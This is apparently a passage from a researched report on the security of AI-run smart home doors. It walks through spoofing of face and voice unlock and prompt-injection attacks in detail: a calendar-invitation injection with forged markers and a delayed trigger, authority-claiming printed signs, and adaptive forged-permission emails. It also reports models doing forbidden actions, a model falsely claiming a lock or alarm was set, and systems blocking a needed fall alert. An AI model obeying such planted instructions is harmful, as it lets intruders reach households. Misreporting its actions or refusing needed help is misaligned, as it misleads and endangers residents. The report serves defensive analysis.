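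A household also needs to know how often a fake gets past both the matcher and the liveness test. Google measures this for phones with the spoof acceptance rate (SAR). Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts fingerprint, face and other biometric unlocking into three classes, based partly on this rate and partly on how well the phone protects the data from tampering.

| Android class | Fakes accepted | Random strangers accepted | Can apps rely on it? |
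|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3, formerly "strong" | 0–7% | 1 in 50,000 | Yes, including to release stored keys |
| Class 2, formerly "weak" | 7–20% | 1 in 50,000 | Yes, but not to release stored keys |
| Class 1, formerly "convenience" | 20–30% | 1 in 50,000 | No |

All three classes have the same limit on how often a device may accept a random stranger. A phone at the bottom of Class 1 could therefore accept a fake of its owner 15,000 times as often as it accepts a stranger's face. A lock maker who advertises only a "1 in 50,000" rate for strangers has not told the buyer how often the lock accepts a photograph.

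Even the lower rates are less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a fake succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a lock that rejects a particular photograph once will often reject it again. Limiting attempts is still worthwhile, and Google requires a limit for the two lower classes, where three failures can force the user back to a PIN, pattern or password.

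Google's test procedure is also demanding. The tester first finds the position where a fake works best, then makes at least ten attempts with each of at least ten people. For a margin of error of five percentage points, Google recommends 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of testing with ten people. Android testers also have to try the fakes at an angle, because face models tend to accept faces more readily when the camera points up at them, as handheld phones usually do and doorbell cameras do with nearly everyone.

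### Phones and locks that open for a photograph

Many products on sale perform far worse than the best algorithms in NIST's evaluation. Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled the face unlock on 133 of them (64%) with a printed photograph. The share fooled was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, which shows little sign of steady progress. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from a consumers' association, which fooled 92 of 133 phones still on sale (69%).

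These percentages are the share of phone models that a photograph could fool, not spoof acceptance rates. Phone makers may still be able to solve the problem. Biometric Update reports from the Which? tests that Samsung's Galaxy S26 has adequate protection, while the Galaxy S25 does not. Banking apps no longer accept 2D face unlock on Android as secure authentication. Apps that control locks should be at least as strict, since a thief may have both the phone and a picture of its owner.

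For a 2026 test, consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei bought 30 popular smart locks from 20 brands. In one trial, a staff member enrolled his face and a colleague then opened the lock with a photograph of him. Three of the models with face unlock opened for a flat photograph taken with an infrared camera, according to 天极网's *一张照片就能开门？* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the test. The account doesn't give the number of models that had face unlock, so the failure rate among them can't be calculated and may be much higher than three in 30.

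OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026) describes the three locks as "easily unlocked with photos". That is slightly too strong, because the attack used an infrared camera, and the reported result doesn't show whether a holiday picture from social media would also have worked. But infrared cameras are ordinary consumer goods, and a lock that accepts any flat picture has failed at the main purpose of its liveness test.

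In SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo*, Wei Mingran, deputy director of the testing centre involved, blames manufacturers' wish for speed, because a lower threshold opens the door faster but makes it less secure. This is probably only part of the explanation. If he means the matching threshold, raising it would do little against a good photograph, which scores nearly as high as the resident. A stricter threshold in the liveness test would help much more, and a manufacturer in a hurry could have weakened that too.

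Most of these locks had a weaker part than the face reader. Of the 30 models, 19 came with a key card, and 12 of those opened with a copied card. 聯合新聞網's *用打印照片秒開門… 中國消協實測智能鎖 這些功能有隱患* adds that a few products sent remote unlocking commands without encryption, so an attacker on the same network could record a command and send it again. Better liveness detection would not have prevented either attack.

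In October 2018, after finding face locks that opened for photographs, China's market regulator recommended turning face recognition off and requiring a combination such as a fingerprint and a password, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese government warns about vulnerability of residential facial recognition smart door locks*. The milder advice in 2026 is that buyers should avoid locks that use only flat pictures and look for ones that measure depth.

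Depth sensing is now fairly cheap, but it doesn't guarantee that a lock works well. The Smart Home Hookup's *Ultimate Smart Lock Review 2026* (2026) compared five face locks costing $89 to $349. Three used a pair of infrared cameras and two used structured light. The reviewer found only the Lockin Veno Solar (structured light) and the Lockly Visage Zeno (infrared cameras) reliable enough to recommend for daily use. The MYPIN and DESLOC locks didn't recognise him in sunglasses. The SwitchBot and MYPIN locks failed in both complete darkness and direct sunlight, and no lock recognised him wearing a mask.

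T3's *SwitchBot launches world's first smart deadbolt lock with 3D facial recognition technology* reported that SwitchBot had promoted its Lock Vision series as projecting more than 20,000 infrared points and working with glasses, hats and makeup. In the review, however, a backwards hat confused the SwitchBot. The reviewer tested how well the locks admitted their owner and reported no attempts to fool them, so his ranking doesn't show how well they resist photographs. The refusals he found help explain the temptation Wei describes.

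### Voices

Speech recognition extracts the words a person says, while speaker recognition compares the sound of their voice with stored samples. Speaker recognition works much as face matching does and can make the same kinds of error.

Amazon and Google offer voice profiles that let an assistant tell the members of a household apart, for example to read out the right person's calendar. This is easier than deciding whether to unlock a door. To choose a calendar, the assistant only has to find the resident whose voice is the closest match, and a mistake is usually a nuisance. To control a lock, it also has to reject everyone else, including people who are trying to sound like a resident.

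Google measures two attacks on voice unlocking separately. The spoof acceptance rate covers recordings of the owner, and the imposter acceptance rate covers people who listen to the owner and imitate the tone and accent. A cloned voice fits neither category well, because it can say words the owner never recorded and may come much closer to the owner's voice than a human mimic could. A product that does well against recordings and mimics could still be vulnerable to clones, so its maker should test clones separately.

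Voice cloning also weakens the test of asking a speaker to repeat a random phrase. This test stops most recordings because the attacker is unlikely to have the right words ready, but someone with a cloned voice can type the phrase and play the result. The system then has to find signs in the sound itself that it came from software or a loudspeaker, despite wind and traffic if the device is on a porch. Similarly, Android testers must use the actual device because a voice model tuned in a silent chamber with several microphones behaves very differently on a single microphone in a noisy place.

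An attacker may be able to command a voice assistant silently, with a laser. *Light Commands*, a study that Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues released in 2019 and presented at a security conference in 2020, used the fact that the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light. When the researchers aimed a laser at a microphone and varied the beam's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command, the device reacted as if someone had spoken. They took control of devices from up to 110 metres away, including from another building. They could open garage doors and unlock front doors through assistants that didn't properly check who was speaking.

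The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving a smart speaker away from the window is a simple and effective precaution. The other weakness the study found was that devices did not check who was speaking. Since Android 10, which Google released in 2019, features such as trusted voice can no longer unlock a phone, only keep an unlocked one open for longer. But voice cloning has become much easier since then, and a laser can carry a cloned voice as well as any other sound, so adding a voice profile protects a door less than it would have in 2019.

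### An impostor at the example doorbell

An intruder can get past Bandini's doorbell by giving the name of an expected guest, without a photograph, a mask or a laser. They could read the name on a parcel or a van, hear it from a neighbour, or overhear the guest, because the doorbell asks each visitor to say their name aloud on the street.

Liveness detection would add almost nothing here, since the impostor is a live person. It would be useful only if the owner added a face matcher, and even then the hardware would limit the choice of tests. The board's single infrared-sensitive camera can't measure depth the way the better locks do. Passive liveness software on a more powerful computer could check the camera's pictures for fakes, and the speaker could play an instruction for the visitor to turn their head.

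Checking the visitor's voice would need a larger change, because the transcript ChatGPT receives doesn't preserve its sound. The owner would have to send the recording to a separate speaker recognition program before deciding whether to open the door.

Both additions would also need samples of the people they should admit. The household can enrol its own members in a few minutes, but they probably have keys. The doorbell was built for plumbers, couriers and people with appointments, most of whom have never been to the house. The owner has no picture or recording of them to compare with, and many would reasonably refuse to supply one for a single visit. They have to prove their identity in some other way, such as with a code that the owner sends them when arranging the visit.

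## Instructions planted in what the model reads, sees or hears

An intruder can try to replace the owner's instructions to the model, rather than posing as a guest those instructions allow in. One way is *prompt injection*, which is text, images or sound from someone other than the user that a model treats as instructions. If it works, the door can open without a matching face, a cloned voice or the name of an expected guest.

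### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

When a user asks an assistant about the day's appointments, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and the calendar entries, some of which other people wrote, into one sequence of text. The model computes its output from the whole sequence. Developers place markers between the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the markers are only more input, and training does not guarantee that the model will follow that priority. A sentence in a calendar entry can therefore still affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the user.

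The DoorBird automation that reacts to an RFID tag isn't vulnerable to planted instructions, because it only compares the number on the tag with a stored number. Whatever an intruder writes to the tag, the result is either a match or no match. A language model's response to outside content isn't limited in this way, which makes it vulnerable but also lets it deal with an invitation or an explanation that nobody foresaw.

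### An invitation that opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used a calendar invitation to open a window and switch on a boiler in an apartment. They attacked three assistants that run on Gemini: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant.

In these assistants, one model, the orchestrator, reads the user's message, plans the work and calls specialised agents for Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and phone functions. Google had already taken two precautions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent returned only its output, not its working material. But the Calendar agent's output includes event titles, and anyone who sends an invitation can choose its title.

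The attacker therefore needs little more than the victim's email address. A setting determines whether the calendar shows invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those the user has responded to. The known-senders option doesn't protect against a former partner or colleague who already counts as a known sender.

The attack starts only when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The Calendar agent then returns the event titles to the orchestrator, which brings the attacker's text into the conversation. In the study, this text contained fake copies of the markers that close the calendar data, followed by a fake user request. It also included an instruction to wait for an ordinary reply, such as a word of thanks, before acting. After Gemini read out the appointments and the user thanked it, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the window.

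The delay got around Google's first precaution, which kept the Calendar agent from starting the Google Home agent. The orchestrator could still start it, and did so in the new turn that began when the user said thanks. The delay also makes the attack harder to notice, because the window opens after a harmless remark and some time after the invitation arrived. The boiler command was a "Hey Google" request, the same general route that lets an automation do things missing from Google's list of actions.

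Nassi and colleagues ran every experiment on their own Gemini accounts and limited the physical effects to their own surroundings. They recorded the attacks on video but give no success rates, so the study shows that the attacks can work but not how often they do. It lists locks among the devices the Google Home agent can control and mentions unlocking doors as a possible aim for a burglar, but it reports no attempt on a lock.

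The study's 14 scenarios, including those involving the window and the boiler, fall into five classes based on how far the effects of the planted text extend.

| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios, with the study's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's replies in one conversation | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Leaves a lasting instruction in Gemini's saved information | Disinformation (low) |
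| Tool misuse | Gets the agent that read the text to use its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gets the orchestrator to start a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

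Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrate all 14, but their evidence for three is weaker. They took the disinformation attack from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They infer that phishing would work because spam did, and that a worm (a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next) would work because they could leak emails.

### How the study rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the security of cars. They scored each attack's impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept only the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The six scores cover the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time needed, the window of opportunity, and how much the victim has to do.

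To attack the window, the attacker needs a laptop (3), a computer science graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day (3) and a routine question from the victim (2).

$$L = \frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". On the study's scale, an open window is a severe safety problem, because a burglar could climb in, and a critical privacy problem, because someone could photograph the people inside. Since the privacy problem is both "critical" and "very likely", the overall risk is critical. If burglary were the only danger, the overall risk would be very high.

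The study reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, though the ratings it lists give a slightly lower figure of ten out of 14, or 71%. Its scale turns any moderate impact into a high risk once the attack is very likely, and 13 of the 14 attacks are rated "very likely", so the lights have the same rating as the boiler. The 73% figure therefore depends largely on how easy it is to send an invitation. None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted text, so a defence that stopped nine attempts in ten would not lower the likelihood rating unless it also made the attack harder to prepare.

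The study then estimates the risk with defences in place. Agents would share only their outputs, one agent or tool could not trigger another without a check, and simple rules would screen inputs and outputs, for example for the symbol that calls an agent. The assistant would also compare its planned action with what it would have done without the outside content, and ask the user to approve actions that involved such content. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors (score 1), doctoral-level expertise (1), inside knowledge of the defences (0) and several months (0), and that the other two scores would stay the same.

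$$L = \frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

This makes the attacks "unlikely" and puts all 14 risks between very low and medium, with the window at medium and the boiler and lights at low. But the limit for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and make the window a high risk again. The researchers estimated these lower ratings for defences they propose, and did not test the ones Google built.

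### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. According to Google's statement, which they print in full, Gemini now asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including ones that control devices or cross from one application to another. Google says it also improved its detection of suspicious web links, added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions, and made Gemini more resistant to instructions inside content that the user supplies. It says it reran the researchers' prompts, and many variations of them, to confirm that the defences worked.

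The attacks opened a real window, so Google's description of the scenarios as "theoretical" is odd. Google may well be right that it has "substantially hardened" the assistants, but its statement gives no figures. Some caution is reasonable, because Google had already publicly described several of these defences, and Nassi and colleagues say that they were either ineffective or not yet in use during the study. The approval step is probably the most important change for a home, since it comes after the planted text has influenced the assistant and doesn't depend on recognising that text.

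### What a visitor can say to the doorbell

On the study's project page, Nassi, Cohen and Yair distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. An attack through a talking doorbell combines the two, because the visitor speaks to the model directly, as a user would, but the household is the victim.

Planted instructions reach the model much more directly in Bandini's doorbell than in the calendar attack, because the transcript of the visitor's answer goes straight to ChatGPT. Asked for a name, a visitor could reply with a sentence that sounds like a message from the owner or a change to the rules. Better transcription would only give ChatGPT a more accurate copy of that sentence. If ChatGPT acts on it, the relay closes without anyone inside having to open an invitation or say thank you.

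RinGPT 2.0 makes this somewhat harder because it extracts the visitor's name before making the request that decides whether to open the door. Planted instructions would have to pass through that step as if they were a name. That is possible in principle, since the Calendar agent also passed on the attacker's text as part of an ordinary result, but a short name leaves much less room for instructions than a whole transcript.

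A visitor who speaks instructions aloud can't easily dictate the markers that the calendar attack imitated, and neighbours may overhear. But the experiments with signs show that an attack doesn't necessarily need markers. Doorbells that send sound directly to a model, without transcribing it first, may have a further weakness, because Nassi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers hid instructions in audio samples. None of these studies tried spoken instructions on a doorbell, so there is no success rate to compare with those for signs.

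### Signs in view of the camera

A written sign can't influence ChatGPT in Bandini's doorbell, because ChatGPT never receives the picture. It can influence a vision-language model, such as one that LLM Vision uses to describe the scene or one that watches a driveway for a particular car. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I), f_t(p)\big),$$

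where $f_v$ turns the image $I$ into numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ produces the answer $y$ from both. The owner's words arrive through $p$ and the words on a sign through $I$, but both end up in $f_l$, where the sign can affect the answer as the owner's request does.

Burbano and colleagues tested misleading signs on models that steer drones and vehicles. They used software to search for effective wording and choose each sign's colour, size and position. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials with a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% with a driving system and 72.8% with a drone looking for a place to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate exceeded 87%. Appearance mattered as well as wording, and in one driving scene a one-word sign that had failed worked when its colours were changed.

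An attacker can also succeed without knowing what the user will ask. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed text in front of a vehicle with a camera and misdirected its navigation in 80% to 98% of trials, depending on the model. Their text addressed the model by the name given in its instructions, because they found that models follow such text more readily. An attacker can usually find a household assistant's name on its box.

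The attack works less well from a distance or at an angle. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the rate ranged from 3% to 31% across the six models, although Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint. In one of their simulations, GPT-4o followed the text in 92% of trials when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, but in 8% when the object filled 3%.

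These limits don't help much at a front door, where the visitor can move the sign closer to the camera. Suppose a doorbell camera has a 90-degree horizontal field of view and a 4:3 picture. At a distance $d$, the picture covers an area $2d$ wide and $1.5d$ high. A sheet of A4 paper, which has an area of about 0.062 square metres, fills about 3% of the picture at 80 centimetres. If the visitor holds out an arm to bring the sheet to 40 centimetres, it fills about 13%.

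Wording also makes a large difference. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) showed three models photographs of a table with toy fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, and asked each model to plan where a robot arm should put an item. They tested 20 notes and one harmless greeting, each with three table arrangements, three phrasings of the command and ten repetitions, for 5,670 trials across the three models. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while the greeting never did.

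These averages include notes that looked like ordinary labels, which never worked. Notes that posed as orders from the system, the operator or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. An intruder would choose the most effective note, which worked in 80% of trials on average across the three models. Burbano's and Ling's higher figures also come from attacks that the researchers had refined, so the gap between the studies is smaller than it looks.

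Notes that tried to rewrite the sorting rule always failed when the command only named a destination. When the command spelled out the whole rule, they succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. Careful written rules about who may come in might therefore make a doorbell easier for an intruder to manipulate, but sorting is a very different task from controlling a front door, and the effect needs testing there.

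In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and wrongly treated it as authoritative. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate mostly to the model largely ignoring text in the picture. Ling and colleagues similarly attribute the low success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku (16% to 35% in simulation) to its weaker reading ability. Models read better with each generation, so this protection is likely to disappear unless developers also train them to distrust what they read.

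All of these models were older, and Samarakoon and colleagues used still photographs and did not move the arm. Their test of three simple defences is useful anyway because the differences are so large.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the picture | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second request that checks the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
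| Covering all text before the model receives the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked best because the model never received the note. A household can do this with a program that finds writing in a picture and paints over it, but this also hides the courier's logo, the address on the parcel and the name on an identity badge. The model doesn't need these details to answer "is anyone there?" Ling and colleagues tried covering only suspicious words, which preserved more of the picture but let more attacks through, because a harmful sign may contain no suspicious words.

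A resident who checks the camera picture may not notice the sign. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with photographs from AI glasses in more than 200 real places, and their attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulation and 60% in real settings. Some of their signs used a language the wearer couldn't read, and others used fluorescent text that people easily overlook. In one scenario, a blind wearer asks whether the way ahead is safe and receives a false answer. The same could happen to a blind resident who relies on a description of the visitor, as SafeAccess provides, so leaving the decision to a person doesn't help if a stranger can influence what that person is told.

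### Trained resistance and filters

Developers mainly defend models by training them to disregard instructions in outside content and by adding a filter, usually a smaller model, that looks for planted instructions before the main model receives them. Both defences work quite well against attacks that resemble the ones in their training data. It is harder to stop an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and keeps changing the text until something gets through.

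Published defences have done badly in that test. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences against indirect prompt injection in 2025 and defeated each in more than half of their attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's own restrictions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports success rates above 90% for the attacks in that study. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attackers used mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity.

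A burglar who tried thousands of sentences on someone's doorbell would attract attention, but he could buy the same doorbell, or pay for access to the same model, and practise at home. The risk then depends on whether an attack that works on one system also works on another.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested prompt injection on an email assistant. The user had only asked the assistant to read and summarise messages, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. Fixed emails that falsely claimed the user's permission succeeded in 0.67% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then had a model write new emails and revise them after each failure, in three separate runs of up to 15 attempts each. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the first of the new emails worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails, sent unchanged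 to other models, succeeded in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of the successful emails contained no obvious command. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's permission. The attacking model had the assistant's written instructions, which a burglar might not have, but the attack needed only a commercial model and a few dozen attempts. The email assistant lacked most of the defences that Nassi and colleagues propose, so this doesn't refute their lower ratings. But the result makes it look optimistic to assume that an attacker would need a cluster of processors and months of expert work.

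Filters did no better against this kind of message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral remark. Two of Meta's filters gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral email 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hard for the filters because they check only the email, without any record of what the user has authorised. A filter on a doorbell's transcript would have the same limitation.

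Training a model against prompt injection can even make it more vulnerable. In the same study, SecAlign-70B, a version of LLaMA-3.3-70B with this extra training, sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model. Both models resisted all 4,300 conventional attacks in a separate set. But when the user asked for a warning about suspicious messages, the original flagged 89.8% of these attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. This is one model, and other training methods may do better. Still, the results show that a model can resist every familiar attack in a test and remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

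### Claims that might be true

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the usual account of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses the harder cases. For example, "the department head has approved this" is a claim rather than an instruction, and whether the assistant should act on it depends on whether it is true.

Their formal argument applies to a door. A visitor says that Anna has asked him to collect a parcel from the hall. Whether he is telling the truth or lying, the doorbell receives the same words and no other evidence, so it must open the door with the same probability $p$ in both cases.

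$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{he is honest}) + P(\text{open} \mid \text{he is lying}) = (1 - p) + p = 1$$

Training can change $p$, but it can't reduce the sum. A doorbell trained to turn away 95% of the liars who tell this story will also turn away 95% of the honest visitors who tell it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their argument holds only when the two cases look identical, and that their proof doesn't show that such pairs must always exist. The doorbell could distinguish the cases with further evidence, such as a code that Anna gave the visitor or confirmation from Anna herself. A person answering the door faces the same problem and solves it in the same way, so the proof is more a reason not to let language models decide on words alone than a criticism of the models.

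Keeping outside content away from device commands suits some devices much better than others. A legitimate calendar invitation never needs to open a window, so a system can refuse every such request without the household losing anything. A talking doorbell can't work this way, because its whole purpose is to act on what strangers say.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* gives a more hopeful view of detection. It argues for combining detectors that work on different principles, so that an attacker has to evade all of them, and for relying on things an attacker can't easily fake, such as where text came from. Checking the source would help with the calendar, where the system knows that an outsider sent the invitation. It would help much less at the door, where everything the visitor says comes from an outsider, whether or not it is true.

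Owners can make models somewhat safer by stating what they must not do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, without trying to deceive them. In a home, a similar message might come from a courier who is allowed to leave a parcel in the hall but also asks for the garage to be opened. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the researchers added an explicit limit to the instructions, GPT-5.2 still did so in 12% of the 100 scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none.

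## Wrong actions with no attacker

A door can open at the wrong time even when nobody is attacking the system. The system may mishear a word or mistake a remark between two residents for a command. It may also send a setting to a device that doesn't exist, carry out a request in a way that defeats its purpose, or do nothing when somebody needs help. Attacks require someone with a motive, but these mistakes can happen during ordinary use, and a household that gives thirty commands a day creates thirty opportunities for one.

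### Misheard words

Developers usually compare speech recognition programs by word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words the person spoke, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the program replaced, dropped and inserted. This measure treats every word as equally important. If a resident says "lock the back door" and the transcript reads "unlock the back door", the error rate is one word in four, or 25%. It would be the same for "lock a back door". A low average therefore doesn't tell an owner how often the program confuses locking with unlocking, or loses the "don't" from "don't unlock the garage".

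A language model can often repair a mishearing from context, as ChatGPT did with "Ronnie Bandini". But context doesn't help when both versions make sense, as with "lock the door" and "unlock the door", which people say about equally often.

The model can also change a command that was already correct. In *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) reports that a resident gave a command to set the bedroom air purifier to 30. The model treated the command as a typing error, replied that it had adjusted the humidifier, and sent the purifier a humidity setting that purifiers don't have.

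### Speech meant for someone else

A microphone in a living room picks up conversations, phone calls and television as well as commands. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell commands from other audio. Two researchers acted out scripted scenes in a home with a smart speaker, smart lights, cameras and a television. Each of the 17 scored clips came with a proposed action, such as turning off a light or calling a contact, and the system had to carry it out, block it or ask the user.

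The system should not act in 14 of the 17 clips, such as those where residents are talking to each other or a yoga pose looks like a fall. The other three show two genuine commands and a real fall, which calls for an emergency alert. Zhang and colleagues report two rates, and count both blocking and asking as not acting.

$$\text{unsafe-execution rate} = \frac{\text{actions carried out when none was needed}}{\text{clips that needed no action}}$$

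$$\text{safe-completion rate} = \frac{\text{needed actions carried out}}{\text{clips that needed an action}}$$

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. A program that blocks every action would be useless in a home, yet it is right in 14 of 17 clips (82.4%). The most accurate model-based system, which checked separately who was being addressed, whether the action was safe and whether anyone had authorised it, blocked all 17 actions, including the alert for the fall.

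| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Needed actions carried out, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with a transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model, three versions | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Vote over three answers | 1 | 0 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
| A judge comparing two models' decisions | 1 | 1 |

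The simple detectors react to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen. Zhang and colleagues noted what such a detector would do in each scene, without running one, and every scene contained something that would set one off. The scores of 14 and three therefore follow from the choice of scenes. A real detector would also miss some cues.

The vision model did worse when given a transcript, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to transcription errors. Even an accurate transcript might mislead a model, because a line from a television drama reads the same as a resident's command. The audio-visual model took no wrong actions with a transcript, but only because it asked the user about all 17 clips.

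The samples are very small. One more wrong action raises the unsafe-execution rate by seven percentage points, and one more completed action raises the safe-completion rate by 33. At 95% confidence, a system with no wrong actions in 14 clips could still have a true unsafe-execution rate of up to 19%, and one that completed none of three could have a true safe-completion rate of up to 63%. The models were also fairly small open ones, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The test is better evidence that these two errors should be measured separately than of how often either happens.

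### Failing to act

None of the nine model configurations raised the alarm for the real fall. The vision model still blocked the alert when given up to 128 frames of the video instead of 16, and with 64 or more it also began to act wrongly in another clip.

The audio-visual model tended to ask the user instead of blocking the action. This could be a good response to a fall if the system called for help when nobody answered. But the model asked about nearly everything, and when Zhang and colleagues ran one version five times, its decision changed between runs in 16 of the 17 clips. Its questions therefore didn't indicate that it had detected something serious.

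Zhang and colleagues suggest combining a physical sensor that detects possible falls with a model that filters out false alarms. They calculate that a system that always made the right choice between the detectors and the vision model would be correct in 16 of 17 clips. This is weak support for the idea, because a system that always made the right choice between "always act" and "always block" would be correct in all 17. No such system exists, and the vision model they tested would have filtered out the one real fall.

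Wrongly keeping a front door shut is usually safer than wrongly opening it, but not when a resident has fallen and needs a caregiver let in. An owner can't judge a system for such a household only by how rarely it opens the door wrongly, because a lock that never opened would make no such mistakes.

### Devices and settings that don't exist

Commands can also go wrong when the system has correctly transcribed them and detected that they are meant for it. Hewitt measured this with open models of up to 14 billion parameters, running locally on one high-end graphics card. Each model received a command and a list of a simulated home's devices and their current settings. It had to return the settings to change, with a one-sentence explanation.

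The largest of the three homes had 24 devices, including locks on the front door and the garage. The test used 390 commands with known answers. Of these, 235 named the device, and the rest named only a property of it, such as brightness. The table shows the percentage of commands with each result in the largest home, using Hewitt's simplest instructions.

| Result | Qwen2.5 14B | Phi-4 14B | WizardLM2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
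|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.4 | 79.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| No action, though a suitable device existed | 12.6 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 26.7 |
| Action, though no suitable device existed | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong device | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Invented device | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Wrong or invented property | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Wrong value | 5.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

Qwen and Phi-4 have almost the same accuracy, but they fail in different ways. Qwen attempted a wrong change in about 10% of cases and Phi-4 in about 19%. An owner who picked Phi-4 for its slightly higher accuracy would get nearly twice as many attempted wrong changes, which might be acceptable for lamps but not for locks.

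An invented device is often harmless in itself, because the hub has nothing to send the command to. The danger is that the system tells the resident the job is done. When Hewitt's system received a command to lock a window, Qwen set the bedroom window to "locked" and reported success, but that window could only be open or closed. In another case, Qwen responded to a request to "enable arming in the flat" by setting the alarm clock for nine o'clock on Saturday and claiming that this would arm the home security system. In both cases, one short correction produced a sensible command, but the resident would first have to notice the mistake.

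The models handled security commands better than average. With the same simple instructions, Gemma 3 12B got 91% of them right, Qwen 86% and Cogito 14B 83%. This group also includes commands for cameras and blinds, so the figures don't show how often a model gets a lock wrong. Even at 91%, a family that gave four such commands a day would have a failure about every three days.

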